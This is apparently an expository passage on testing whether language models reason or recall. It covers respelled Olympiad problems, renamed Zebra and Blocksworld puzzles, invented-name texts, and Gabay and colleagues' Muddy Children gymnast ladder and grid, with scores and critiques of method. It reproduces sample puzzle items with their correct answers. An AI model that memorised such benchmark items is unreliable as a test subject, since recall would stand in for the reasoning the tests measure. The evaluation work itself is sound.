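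If a respelling swaps e with o and i with u, the two words become *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*. Someone who knows Turkish will no longer recognise them, but the rule still works, with -suz after o and -siz after i. If e instead becomes o while i becomes ü, the first word becomes *ovsüz*, and its vowels no longer match in the natural way. A solver who expects similar sounds to go together would find the problem much harder and perhaps impossible. A valid respelling must therefore keep each of the four vowel pairs intact, though the pairs can trade places.

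The experts on the team wrote a separate set of rules for each problem. They first decided what counts as one unit, since the letters in a combination such as *sh* have to move together. Then they solved the problem and noted which properties of the sounds the solution uses. Letters that play the same part in the solution could trade places, and letters with a unique role stayed fixed. In the Somali problem, the ending -tay becomes -day after four throaty consonants, written q, c, x and an apostrophe. Those four could trade places only with one another, and t and d stayed fixed.

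Some whole words also had to keep their original spelling. In a problem about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants started by guessing that *bòkòsè* was borrowed from the English "box". Respelling that word would remove a legitimate clue. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

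Each problem yielded up to six respellings. The best scores fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the respelled ones, where 1 would mean that every answer matched exactly. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, set the top score of 0.48. The paper tested no models from 2026, so the figures say little about current ones. Extra reasoning helped: Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled problems with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off. But even the best models were inconsistent across spellings. If a model's score on each question is its worst result over the different versions, GPT-5 falls to 0.29. (Some of that fall is inevitable, because the worst of several attempts is always lower than the average.)

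Khouja and colleagues also tested whether models were getting answers without reasoning. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the questions without the example sentences needed to solve them by reasoning. GPT-4o still scored 0.08 in the original spelling and 0.02 in the respelled versions, while Llama scored 0.05 and 0.03. Many of those successes could be lucky guesses at a number or a single letter, but on the answers that are hard to guess, GPT-4o scored 0.07 in the original spelling and 0.01 after respelling. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without the examples.

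The Welsh example shows that the model knew the language, but not that it had seen the puzzle. The researchers tried to separate the two by testing four models on five Olympiad problems from 2025 before anyone had published them online. After respelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with thinking from 0.25 to 0.20, and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.08. Five problems is a small sample, but all four models scored lower on puzzles whose answers they couldn't have memorised. Across the full set, some of the largest drops were on widely spoken languages such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian, which also suggests that respelling mainly stops models from using their knowledge of the language. People did worse too. In a trial with 172 participants on six of the easier problems, those who received respelled versions scored about six percentage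 points lower.

### The Zebra puzzle with new words

The evidence for recall is more direct when a puzzle has one famous answer. In the Zebra puzzle and the similar Einstein puzzle, five people live in five houses, and clues link their nationalities, pets, drinks and so on. Both solutions are widely available online. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) kept the logic of the clues but replaced the contents of one to five categories, for instance turning the drinks into hobbies. They scored the share of cells in the five-by-five grid that a model filled in correctly, where guessing gives 0.2.

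GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Replacing all five categories lowered their scores to about 0.2. Keeping the categories but replacing every item in them, so that a yellow house became an azure one, lowered them about as much. The new words were ordinary English and the clues still made sense, so the models still had the help of meaningful words.

When only some categories had changed, DeepSeek-R1 filled the unchanged rows perfectly and made all its mistakes in the changed ones. This is what you would expect from a solver that remembered the published grid. Most of the clues link items from different rows, so a solver working from the clues would have to work out the rows together and would have no reason to make mistakes only in the changed ones. The unchanged rows keep their published answers, so the more of the puzzle a tester leaves unchanged,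 the more of it a model can fill in from memory. Testers who rename a puzzle in stages should therefore score the changed and unchanged parts separately.

The open-weight models did about as well on the changed puzzles as on newly generated ones of the same size. This supports the same explanation, that the models mostly couldn't solve grids this large without a remembered answer.

### What to replace, and with what

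A tester who wants a top level with no clues to the source should replace every name, including those outside the problem itself. The prompt that *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* prints for fully renamed puzzles still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain" and calls the domain "mystery-blocks". Both labels identify the task as a blocks problem. Titles, comments, file names, worked examples and object names can all reveal the source.

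Intermediate levels are useful if the tester wants to know how much familiar wording a model needs. They are easiest to interpret when each level keeps the replacements of the level below and adds more. Otherwise a model might do better at 75% than at 50% just because the 75% version keeps a particularly helpful name that the 50% version replaced.

A PDDL file defines each action completely, so the solver doesn't need the action's name to be meaningful. A puzzle written in prose relies on the ordinary meanings of some of its words. Muddy Children doesn't define "know", "see" or "at least one", and replacing them with random strings would make it unsolvable. The words that can be replaced are those the solution never uses, such as "muddy", "forehead", "father" and the children's names. A renamed prompt could begin: "Three zorps are each either dax or not dax. Each zorp can see whether the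 others are dax, but not whether it is dax itself." This version keeps the ordinary meanings of the reasoning words, but also the puzzle's very recognisable outline.

The replacements can be random strings or ordinary words with the wrong meaning, and these test different things. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 15 sets of replacement names on the same 300 puzzles, and QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. A tester who used only one set could therefore have reported almost any result in that range. The model did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting or a court case, or suggested reversible actions, such as opening and closing, while unrelated words lowered its accuracy less.

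When random strings replaced the action names, QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the familiar actions. It needed only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 when the names were misleading words. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. Published renamings can become familiar to models too, so testers should generate new names for every study.

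*EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a robot-planning system, reports a similar result. The version with deceptive words was the hardest for Qwen3-32B, which reasoned at greater length and needed a larger reasoning budget to do well. Misleading words therefore add the task of continually ignoring what a word like "attack" normally means. Random strings are the better default for a ladder because they remove meaning without adding a false one. A tester who also wants to measure resistance to misleading words should use a separate rung for it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) used a set that mixes non-specific and deceptive replacements, so a tester can't tell which kind caused a drop on that set.

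Even random strings remove helpful meaning along with the remembered solution. Someone who has never heard of Blocksworld can guess what "pick-up" does, but not what "act1" does. Kharlapenko and colleagues found evidence that this matters inside QwQ-32B. As the model reasoned, its internal representation of a misnamed action gradually came to resemble its representations of the same action under other names. When the researchers inserted these later representations near the start of a new attempt, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. At least some of the failures therefore came from the time it took to learn the new vocabulary.

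Random strings also make the text harder to process. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses few tokens for common words and letter sequences and breaks unusual ones into fragments. Khouja and colleagues tested whether this explained the losses from respelling. They gave the multilingual model Aya 23 35B the same problems with a dash between all the letters, and again with every letter as its own token. Neither change raised its score, and they conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the drop. But with normal tokenisation, the model scored 0.087 on the original spelling and 0.050 on the respelled one, while with dashes it scored 0.051 and 0.045. Most of the gap disappeared because the score on the original spelling fell. These scores are very low, and breaking up the words may also have kept the model from recognising a language it knew, so the experiment can't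 show how much the tokens themselves contributed.

Unpublished problems, like the Olympiad ones, can help testers estimate how much unfamiliar symbols alone lower a score. A tester can write a planning domain that no model has seen, with sensible English names, and then rename it in the same way as Blocksworld. If renaming lowers a model's score by ten points on the new domain and thirty on Blocksworld, the unfamiliar symbols account for roughly ten of the thirty points, and only the other twenty could come from the model no longer recognizing a familiar problem.

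## Retelling the problem in a new setting

Replacing "muddy" with "dax" still leaves a puzzle about creatures who can see one another but not themselves, and a model may recognise it from that alone. The next step away from the seed problem is to change the story. A retold puzzle can still be an isomorphic variant, but this is harder to guarantee than with a planning file, which states every rule. A story leaves some rules unstated because the scene makes them obvious, and a tester who changes the scene can drop those rules without noticing.

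### From muddy children to Olympic gymnasts

The gymnast puzzle by Gabay and colleagues matches Muddy Children piece by piece:

| Muddy Children | Gymnasts | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Gymnasts | All reason perfectly and answer truthfully, and everyone knows this |
| Mud on the forehead | A place in the final | Each agent has it or doesn't, and any combination is possible |
| Seeing the other foreheads | A sheet with everyone else's results | Each agent knows every status except their own, and everyone knows this |
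| The father's announcement | The coach's announcement | It is true, and all hear it together |
| The father's repeated question | The coach's repeated question | All answer at once, and all hear the answers |
| "Is your forehead muddy?" | "Did you make it into the final?" | "Yes" means having the property that the announcement counts |

Any number of children can be muddy, but a real competition usually fixes the number of finalists in advance. If the gymnasts knew that exactly two of them would go through, each could count the finalists on her sheet and work out her own result at once. The published prompt doesn't say how many places there are, so the puzzle still works, but a tester who added the number for realism would ruin it.

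A gymnast who fell off the beam can probably guess her result, whereas a child has no similar hint about whether she is muddy. The prompt therefore limits the gymnasts to using the round number, the answers from previous rounds, and what they know about the others.

The same sentence also sets the timing by allowing the gymnasts to use only answers from previous rounds. If the coach instead asked them one by one, with Anne and Bob in the final and Cath out, Anne would say that she doesn't know. Bob can see that Cath is out, so he would reason that if he were out too, Anne would have known her result. He would then know his own result in round 1 instead of round 2, and the answer key would be wrong.

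The sheets are the weakest part of the retelling. In the original puzzle, the father arranges the children in a semicircle, so each child can see the others and see that they are looking back. The prompt for the retelling describes what is on every sheet and forbids the gymnasts from sharing the information, which closes a loophole that the sheets created. But it never establishes that the gymnasts know what is on one another's sheets. Most readers will assume that they do, and the answer key depends on that assumption. One more sentence would fix the problem: "The coach tells all the gymnasts that each sheet lists every result except its holder's own."

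This has to be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Van Ditmarsch includes the sentence "All this is commonly known" in the puzzle itself. *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle (work in progress)* (2023) also makes it common knowledge that the father is truthful and that all the children hear him.

### A plausible retelling that breaks the puzzle

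Suppose a tester modernises the story. The coach e-mails each gymnast the results of all the others, and nobody knows what anyone else has received. Then the coach gathers the gymnasts and announces that at least one of them made the final. Anne and Bob made it, but Cath did not.

In round 1 nobody knows, just as in the original. Anne sees that Bob is in and Cath is out, but she can't work out her own status from Bob's silence. The usual argument is that if she were out, Bob would have seen two gymnasts who were out, and he would have known. This assumes that Bob's e-mail arrived and mentioned her. If it omitted her or never arrived, he would have stayed silent whether she was in or not. Silence in later rounds has the same possible explanation, so the correct answer for Anne is "I don't know" in every round, while the answer key has "Yes" for round 2.

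In this version, every gymnast knows exactly as much about the results as before, but no longer knows what the others know.

A tester who tries the story only on an easy instance could miss the mistake. If the coach says "at least two" and a gymnast's e-mail lists only one finalist, she knows that she is the second, whatever the others have read. Of the 55 pivotal questions in which the questioned agent has the hidden property, 10 are easy in this way because the number of finalists equals the announced bound. In the other 45, the answer key is wrong for the e-mail version.

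The announcement can fail in a similar way. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, point out that if the father had secretly told each child the same thing, it "would have been of no help at all". With three muddy children, everyone already knows that everyone knows there is mud. To solve the puzzle, they need one more level of knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows there is mud. In general, *k* muddy children start with *k* − 1 levels and need *k*. A public announcement supplies every level at once, but secret conversations don't supply the missing one.

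Van Ditmarsch describes a subtler failure, in which the father promises each child an envelope containing the information but doesn't say when it will arrive. If two children are muddy, nobody ever steps forward, even if all the envelopes arrived before the first request, because Anne can't tell whether Bob got his in time. A coach who texts the gymnasts separately may create the same doubt.

### Settings that contradict what the model knows

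In the published example of Rung II, "you" are the singer Lizzo, and the coach announces that at least two of the ten gymnasts made the final. In round 1, the finalists knew their result and the others didn't. It is now round 2, your sheet shows one finalist, and the question is whether you made the final. The answer is yes, because there must be at least two finalists and everyone else on your sheet is out.

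Almost everything in a model's training data about Lizzo suggests the opposite. But the model hardly has to reason about what the other gymnasts know, because the number of finalists equals the announced minimum and the announcement alone gives the answer. The answer would be the same in the e-mail version. A better example would keep Lizzo and the one visible finalist but have the coach announce "at least one", with nobody knowing in round 1 whether they are a finalist. The answer would still be yes, but the model would have to infer it from the other finalist's silence.

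The name also biases the model toward "No", which makes "Yes" questions harder and "No" questions easier. This is one more reason to report the two kinds separately. Testers can also use a mix of names, some that suggest "Yes" and some that suggest "No". The example for the top rung uses the gymnast Simone Biles, whose career suggests "Yes".

Gabay and colleagues credit the device to earlier work. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested how celebrity names affected models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In one problem, Taylor Swift is about to go on tour in 2027. The model must judge whether it is more likely that her first show is a flop, or that her first show is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets for the tour. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first. When the researchers replaced the celebrities in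 100 such problems with ordinary names like Lauren, the models did better.

Swift's fame distracts by making the wrong option tempting but contradicts nothing in the problem, whereas Lizzo's career conflicts with the story. Rung II therefore adds both a new story and a conflict with known facts, and either could lower the score. The 2024 study found effects of both kinds. Models did worse with celebrity names, and also when the animals were changed in a famous puzzle about racing 25 horses.

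The conflict affects some models much more than others. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models short arguments such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. The strongest models scored less than two points lower when logic and common sense disagreed than when they agreed, while the worst-affected model scored 46.9 points lower. The study counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so some of the gap may come from models rejecting valid arguments too often. On a ladder, a weak model could fail the Lizzo questions because of the name and look as if it had been relying on the mud and the father.

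The remedy is to split the rung in two. The first rung has gymnasts and no famous names, and the second adds Lizzo to the same instances. The later version of Gabay and colleagues' paper drops the famous names.

### What invented names do to a model's answers

A tester can also avoid the conflict by using people and places that don't exist. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues did this in *MemoReason* (2026) with 100 texts, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They wrote 12 questions for each text and made ten versions of it with invented people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. In one version, a place called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and a "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" forms in 1949. One question is how many years passed between the two events.

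Replacement numbers had to add up where the originals did, as in a text with 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead. Events had to stay in the same order, and people's ages had to be realistic. The annotators also toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would still identify a real person after the name was changed.

The questions that require reasoning fall into two groups. In the first, the correct answer changes with the replacements, as the number of years does when the dates change. All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of these questions, and every drop was statistically significant. In the second group, the correct answer stays the same. Score changes on these questions ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a significant drop.

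The first group shows that familiar content helps a model even when the text contains everything needed to answer. One possible reason is that the model answers from recall instead of the text. If so, its wrong answers on the invented texts should often match the right answers for the real ones, but only 1.0 to 3.2% did. Because a text about Velanthor may not prompt any recall, Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0 to 3.2%. So models rarely gave the original answer when the text had changed it, though recall may still have helped them answer some of the real questions correctly.

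The second group is closer to a reduction ladder, since a gymnast's result doesn't depend on anyone's name. Its results suggest that unfamiliar names don't reliably lower a score when the answer stays the same. But the margins of error are several points wide, so the six models without a significant drop may still have had a small one. The two groups also contain different questions, so the gap between them can't be attributed entirely to whether the answer changed.

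Tighidet and colleagues also tested seven models with only some of the names and numbers replaced. Six of them scored lowest when 50 to 80% were invented, and 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when all were. Mixing real and invented facts may confuse a model more than a fully invented text does, but the difference is too small to be sure.

### Checking a new story

The first check is whether the story is new. Gabay and colleagues compared their stories with known puzzles and found no match. Van Ditmarsch's history shows how easily a search can miss a related puzzle. In 1956 a Dutch weekly printed a puzzle about an Olympic rowing team whose coach puts a coloured cap on each rower's head, where the rower can't see it. Its rules differ from those of Muddy Children, but it has Olympic athletes, a coach and a hidden status. Van Ditmarsch and a colleague found it by leafing through decades of the magazine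 in a university library. A tester should search for the puzzle's structure as well as its story.

Next, someone who hasn't seen the original instance should read the new prompt, write down the agents, their statuses, the announcement and the observation matrix, and run the solver on them. If the result differs from the answer key, the retelling has changed or lost something. The solver can't detect the e-mail mistake, though, because it assumes that every agent knows the whole matrix, so it would return "Yes" for Anne in both versions.

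For that, people have to solve the puzzle and note every assumption they needed. They should get instances where the announcement alone isn't enough. Human checking takes time but finds many problems. When Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft their questions and answers, almost half of the pairs needed changes. People can also judge fairly consistently whether a rewrite keeps the task the same. Two annotators working independently on 240 of Zhang and colleagues' rewrites agreed 95% of the time.

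A model can write the first draft of a retelling. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* describes asking a model to move a puzzle to a new setting while keeping its logic and answer, and 75% of the resulting puzzles needed little or no editing. But the procedure also rejected any draft that the same model then answered incorrectly. On a ladder, this would discard the retellings that might reveal a drop in performance.

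Each rung needs several stories, because a single story could mislead a tester as badly as a single set of replacement names. A story could also make the problem easier. *StoryCoder* (2026) improved models' results on programming problems by retelling them as narratives, which helped more than paraphrasing them. The narratives brought out each problem's structure, including its constraints and goal.

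The later version of Gabay and colleagues' paper has four new stories built from the same instances. Besides the gymnasts, they feature patients at a health screening, tenants whose flats have had a safety inspection, and singers in a contest. The tenants wear green or red lanyards and stand in a circle, so they can all see one another looking, as the children could. The singers have stickers on their backs, and to see everyone else's they would have to stand in a ring facing outwards and look over their shoulders. A tester should report the score for each story as well as the average. If a model does well on three stories and badly on the fourth, the tester should recheck the fourth story before blaming the model.

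## Changing the structure: the Muddy Children ladder and the grid that replaced it

A model can still translate a puzzle back into Muddy Children, however strange the story, as long as everyone sees everyone else. The top rung of the March 2026 ladder makes that much harder by letting each gymnast know only some of the results. Scores fell sharply on this rung, but it also changed several other things. A revised version of the paper replaced the ladder with a grid, which fixed some of these problems.

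### The first version

Gabay and colleagues tested eight models on the ladder's three rungs and left four of them out of the main analysis. On Muddy Children itself, those four scored below or barely above 41.7%, which a model can get by always answering "I don't know", and they tended to repeat one answer. The other four models did worse as they went up the ladder, with the sharpest drop on Rung III. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were:

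| Rung | Questions | Accuracy | Explanations judged reductive, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: Muddy Children | 1,320 | 97.6% | 62 |
| II: gymnasts, famous name | 1,320 | 96.7% | 54 |
| III: gymnasts, random matrix | 374 | 66.8% | 15 |

Gemini answered about 12 fewer questions correctly, out of 1,320, when the puzzle changed from children to gymnasts. Because the drop is so small, it hardly matters that Rung II changes the story and the name at the same time.

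The high scores on the first two rungs are weaker evidence of deduction than they look, because only 100 of the 1,320 questions fall in the pivotal round. Gemini got about 32 questions wrong on Rung I and 44 on Rung II. If all of those had been pivotal questions, it would have answered only 68% of them correctly on Rung I and 56% on Rung II. The averages don't rule this out. (The revised version did, by asking only pivotal questions.)

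The 374 questions on Rung III probably come from 34 arrangements of gymnasts, each asked about in 11 rounds, since 374 is 34 × 11. Questions about the same arrangement are closely related, so the rung provides less evidence than 374 separate puzzles would. There is also no baseline for the score of 66.8%. It would be poor if "I don't know" were the right answer to 60% of the questions, but fairly good if that were the right answer to 20%.

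### One missing line of sight

Three children are enough to show that Rung III is a same-method variant. Anne and Bob are muddy, Cath is clean, and the father says that at least one child is muddy. In an earlier example, Anne could not see Bob. Here she can see Bob but not Cath, and everyone knows this. Bob and Cath still see everyone but themselves.

| Worlds left | Everyone sees the others | Anne can't see Cath |
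|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 8 |
| After the announcement | 7 | 7 |
| After round 1 | 4: AB, AC, BC, ABC | 5: A, AB, AC, BC, ABC |
| After round 2 | 1: AB | 2: AB, ABC |
| After round 3 | 1: AB | 2: AB, ABC |

*Grounded Continuation* (2026) uses the puzzle to illustrate a program for checking conversations. It traces the same instance with full sight and also gets 8, 7, 4 and 1.

In round 1, no child knows if they are muddy, whether or not Anne can see Cath. If all the children can see each other, this rules out the three worlds with a single muddy child. If Anne can't see Cath, world A, where only Anne is muddy, remains possible. In that world, Anne would see that Bob was clean, but Cath could be the muddy one, so Anne would have stayed silent.

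In round 2, Anne would normally reason that Bob must have seen mud on her, or he would have known in round 1. But now he might have seen it on Cath, so Anne can't rule out BC, in which she is clean. Bob can't tell A from AB, and Cath can't tell AB from ABC, so nobody knows in round 2 either.

This second silence rules out three more worlds. In A and AC, Anne would have known after round 1 that she was muddy, because she would have seen that Bob was clean. In BC, Bob and Cath would both have known that they were muddy. That leaves AB and ABC. Anne and Bob are muddy in both, so they step forward in round 3. They would do so whether Cath was muddy or clean, so she learns nothing from it and never finds out which she is.

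Under the short rule, Anne and Bob would step forward in round 2 and Cath in round 3, which is wrong for all three. Partial sight is attractive to a tester because the method still works when the short rule fails.

### What else changed on Rung III

If only the lines of sight had changed, the drop to 66.8% would be easier to interpret. But several other features changed with them:

| | Rungs I and II | Rung III |
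|---|---|---|
| Who sees whom | Everyone sees all the others | A random matrix decides |
| Announcement in the printed examples | "At least two" | "At most two" |
| Agents with the hidden property | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| Questions | 1,320, the same set-ups on both rungs | 374, from set-ups of its own |
| Agents who can see their own status | None | Some, though never the questioned one |

Most retellings of the puzzle use a lower bound. An upper bound reverses the usual reasoning. If the announcement is "at most two", a gymnast who sees two finalists knows that she is not one. A model could therefore have lost points on Rung III because of the announcement alone, even with everyone in full view.

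Agents who can see themselves break one of the puzzle's basic conditions. In van Ditmarsch's description of Muddy Children, it is common knowledge at the start that no child knows whether they are muddy, so a child who says "I know" gives the others information. On Rung III, a gymnast who can see her own result says "I know" in round 1 whatever the others' results are, so the others learn nothing from her answer. A solver has to find these gymnasts on the diagonal of the matrix and ignore their replies.

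In the printed example, the model plays gymnast 0, Simone Biles, and sees that gymnasts 3 and 9 are out. The coach has said that at most two gymnasts made the final. Gymnasts 1, 3, 8 and 9 knew their results in round 1 because they can see themselves, so their answers don't help Biles. She can infer only that none of the other gymnasts saw two finalists. That would be true if nobody had made the final or if only Biles had, so the correct answer in round 2 is "I don't know".

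A model could answer this question correctly either by following the whole argument or by giving up when faced with a table of a hundred digits, so a correct answer doesn't show which it did.

### What Gemini's explanations show

In the first version, Gabay and colleagues measured accuracy and also judged whether Gemini's explanations relied on reduction, using 100 explanations from each rung. The share that did fell from 62% on Muddy Children to 54% on the gymnasts and 15% on Rung III.

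The first of these changes is too small to interpret, because with 100 explanations per rung, a gap of eight points would arise by chance about one time in four. The fall to 15% is far too large to be chance, but it is also expected from the design, because the short rule doesn't work with a random matrix. The 62% is more surprising, because it means that more than a third of the explanations didn't rely on a familiar template even on the original puzzle, where a model could simply recite the rule.

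These labels warrant caution for two reasons. First, Gabay and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed, and it isn't always obvious whether an explanation is reductive. An explanation like "if I were clean, Bob would have known in round 1" might derive the answer or repeat a textbook argument. Second, the prompt tells the model to give its answer first and explain on a new line, so the explanation could be a justification composed afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it writes its visible answer, and the explanation needn't match that earlier reasoning.

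Anyone repeating this analysis should compare the labels with the scores. If the 15 reductive explanations on Rung III mostly came with wrong answers, that would be good evidence that Gemini was applying the familiar rule where it doesn't work. If they came with right answers about as often as the other explanations did, a tester could learn very little about the errors from the style of explanation.

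### From ladder to grid

The revised version drops the word "ladder" and calls the strategy of applying a known solution "pattern-based reasoning" instead of "reduction". It arranges the puzzles in a grid, with seven stories as columns and two settings as rows. Three stories are classic (Muddy Children, the wise men with coloured hats, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour) and four are new (the gymnasts, the patients, the tenants and the singers). In the symmetric setting, everyone sees everyone else. In the asymmetric setting, a random observation matrix determines who sees whom. Each of the 14 cells has 100 puzzles, for a total of 1,400.

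The grid fixes several of the earlier problems. All the printed prompts use "at least", the famous names are gone, and every question comes in the pivotal round. The seven stories in each row share the same 100 instances. Partial sight appeared on the ladder only after the story had changed, but the grid includes it in all seven stories, so a tester can give a model the muddy children with partial sight.

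The asymmetric puzzles all have ten agents, the announcement "at least eight", and a question about round 3. Gabay and colleagues chose round 3 because they consider the first two too shallow. In round 1, an agent only has to compare what it sees with the announcement, and in round 2 it only has to use one set of replies. Round 3 is the first that requires reasoning about what the agents concluded from one another. They chose "at least eight" because puzzles that first become solvable in round 3 are most common around that bound.

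In the printed example, the model plays child 0 in a group of ten. At least eight children are muddy, so at most two are clean. Child 0 sees mud on children 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, sees that child 9 is clean, and can't see 1, 6 or 8. In round 1, children 4, 5, 6 and 7 knew whether they were muddy, because the matrix lets them see themselves. In round 2, children 2 and 3 knew as well. The model is asked whether child 0 is muddy.

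A short solution starts with child 2, who can't see child 9. If child 2 had seen only muddy faces, the replies in round 1 would have fitted equally well with everyone being muddy or with child 2 being the only clean one, so child 2 couldn't have known in round 2. But child 2 did know, so child 2 must see a clean face, and it must belong to child 1, 6 or 8. Together with child 9, that makes two clean children, which is the maximum. Child 0 is therefore muddy, and the answer is "Yes".

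The argument is only a few sentences long and doesn't require listing all 56 worlds that fit the announcement, but it is hard to find. A solver has to notice, in a table of a hundred zeros and ones, that child 2 can't see child 9 and that this matters. A model capable of inferring what one child sees from what another child knows could still misread the table.

### What the scores mean

The revised paper reports a measure called macro F1 for the four models in its main analysis. It combines two quantities for each possible answer. For "Yes", precision is the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the puzzles with the answer "Yes" on which the model says so. With precision P and recall R,

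F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "Yes" and the F1 for "No". "I don't know" is never correct in the pivotal round, so it has no F1 of its own, but a model that gives this answer loses recall. Gabay and colleagues calculate the score separately for each story and then average over the classic and the new ones.

| Model | Classic stories, symmetric | New stories, symmetric | Classic stories, asymmetric | New stories, asymmetric |
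|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In the symmetric setting, three of the models did essentially as well on the new stories as on the original, and GPT-5-nano did only slightly worse. As Gabay and colleagues point out, this contrasts with earlier studies in which small changes of wording clearly hurt performance. The way these models solve the puzzle doesn't depend on mud, hats or eye colour. They may be translating the story about gymnasts back into the one about children, or working from the facts of each puzzle. Either would produce this row of results.

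The asymmetric scores are lower than they look. The correct answer is "Yes" in 60 of the 100 puzzles and "No" in 40. A model that answered by coin toss would get a macro F1 of about 0.50, and one that always answered "Yes" would get 0.375. So Gemini did no better than a coin toss on the classic stories, and GPT-5 did worse than always answering "Yes".

GPT-5-nano's 0.08 needs a different explanation, because random guessing should score higher. To score this low, a model must either get the answer backwards nearly every time or almost never answer "Yes" or "No". The second seems much more likely, and it may also have lowered GPT-5's scores. If every mistake GPT-5 made was an "I don't know", its scores would mean that it solved roughly 20% of the classic puzzles and 39% of the new ones. If it always answered "Yes" or "No", the same scores would mean that it was mostly guessing, and guessing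 badly on the classic stories. F1 alone can't distinguish these cases, so testers should publish how many times a model gave each answer.

A cautious solver might also have a good reason to say "I don't know". Like the original gymnast prompt, the asymmetric prompts never establish that the agents know what the others can see. But a careful reader can infer that they do, because the answers in the later rounds make little sense otherwise.

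### Why GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano went opposite ways

The most puzzling result in the grid is in the asymmetric row, where GPT-5 did much better on the new stories than on the classic ones, while GPT-5-nano did worse. Gabay and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant and attribute both to familiarity. By their account, the classic stories help GPT-5-nano because it relies on familiar templates, but they trigger associations that mislead GPT-5, such as the rule about counting muddy faces.

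Both explanations are possible, because a famous story can remind one solver that silence carries information and lead another to use a rule that no longer works. But if familiarity can either raise or lower a score, almost any difference between the stories would have fitted one explanation or the other. The explanation for GPT-5 can be tested, because it predicts that the model's wrong answers on the classic stories should often be the ones that the counting rule gives. If they are mostly "I don't know", the story has instead changed how readily the model commits to an answer.

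The averages also cover only three classic stories and four new ones, so a single odd story could account for a good part of the gap. There is some reason to check for this, because two of the new stories use sheets of paper, while the other two put the agents in a room where they can look at one another, as all three classic stories do.

### What separates the two rows

The grid isolates the effect of the story well within each row. The difference between the rows is harder to interpret, because moving from one to the other both breaks the familiar rule and makes the puzzle more laborious.

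Gabay and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity is part of the cause. Published puzzles of this kind mostly use the symmetric setting, where a formula gives the answer, so models have had little practice with anything else. That is plausible, but no cell in the grid tests it. A model that had never seen Muddy Children and occasionally misread the matrix could produce the same pattern.

The rows also differ in bound and round. The asymmetric puzzles all have a bound of eight and the question in round 3, while the symmetric puzzles use every bound and every pivotal round from 1 to 10. Only two of the 100 symmetric puzzles match the asymmetric ones on both. These differences can't explain the drop, because the best models solved nearly all the symmetric puzzles, including those with longer histories.

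The random matrices still let agents other than the one questioned see themselves. The symmetric prompts also still state that the muddy children were the ones who knew, which reveals the answer to the 45 "No" puzzles. The asymmetric prompts list the children who knew by number, without this hint. The hint can't explain the near-perfect scores, which also require correct answers to the 55 "Yes" puzzles, but it makes the top row easier than it should be.

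### The models that had to answer first

Gabay and colleagues tested nine models in the revised study and excluded five because they scored so poorly on the symmetric Muddy Children puzzle. GPT-4 and Mistral Small scored 52%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 48%, and OLMo 3 7B and Claude Opus 4.6 both 46%. OLMo answered "No" 99% of the time, which is enough to score about 46% because 45 of the 100 correct answers are "No".

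Claude Opus 4.6's result is surprising because the model dates from 2026 and is far more capable than GPT-5-nano, which got nearly all of these puzzles right. The likely reason is the prompt, which requires the answer before the explanation. Only the first non-empty line is scored. The four models in the main analysis can all think before they produce that line. GPT-4, Mistral Small and the OLMo model can't, so they have to answer before writing any steps. Opus 4.6 can think first if the user turns that option on, but the description of the experiment doesn't include this setting.

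If the option was off, the 46% measures how well Opus 4.6 can answer such a puzzle immediately, without working it out, and is very little evidence of whether the model can solve it. A strong model could then fail even the seed problem because of the format, though it has almost certainly read the solution many times. A tester can avoid this by asking every model to reason first and put its answer on the last line, and by reporting the thinking settings.

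### Newer models

All four models in the main analysis date from 2025, and newer ones have superseded them. Their scores in the asymmetric row are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. Gabay and colleagues have released their code and puzzles, so anyone can run the grid again.

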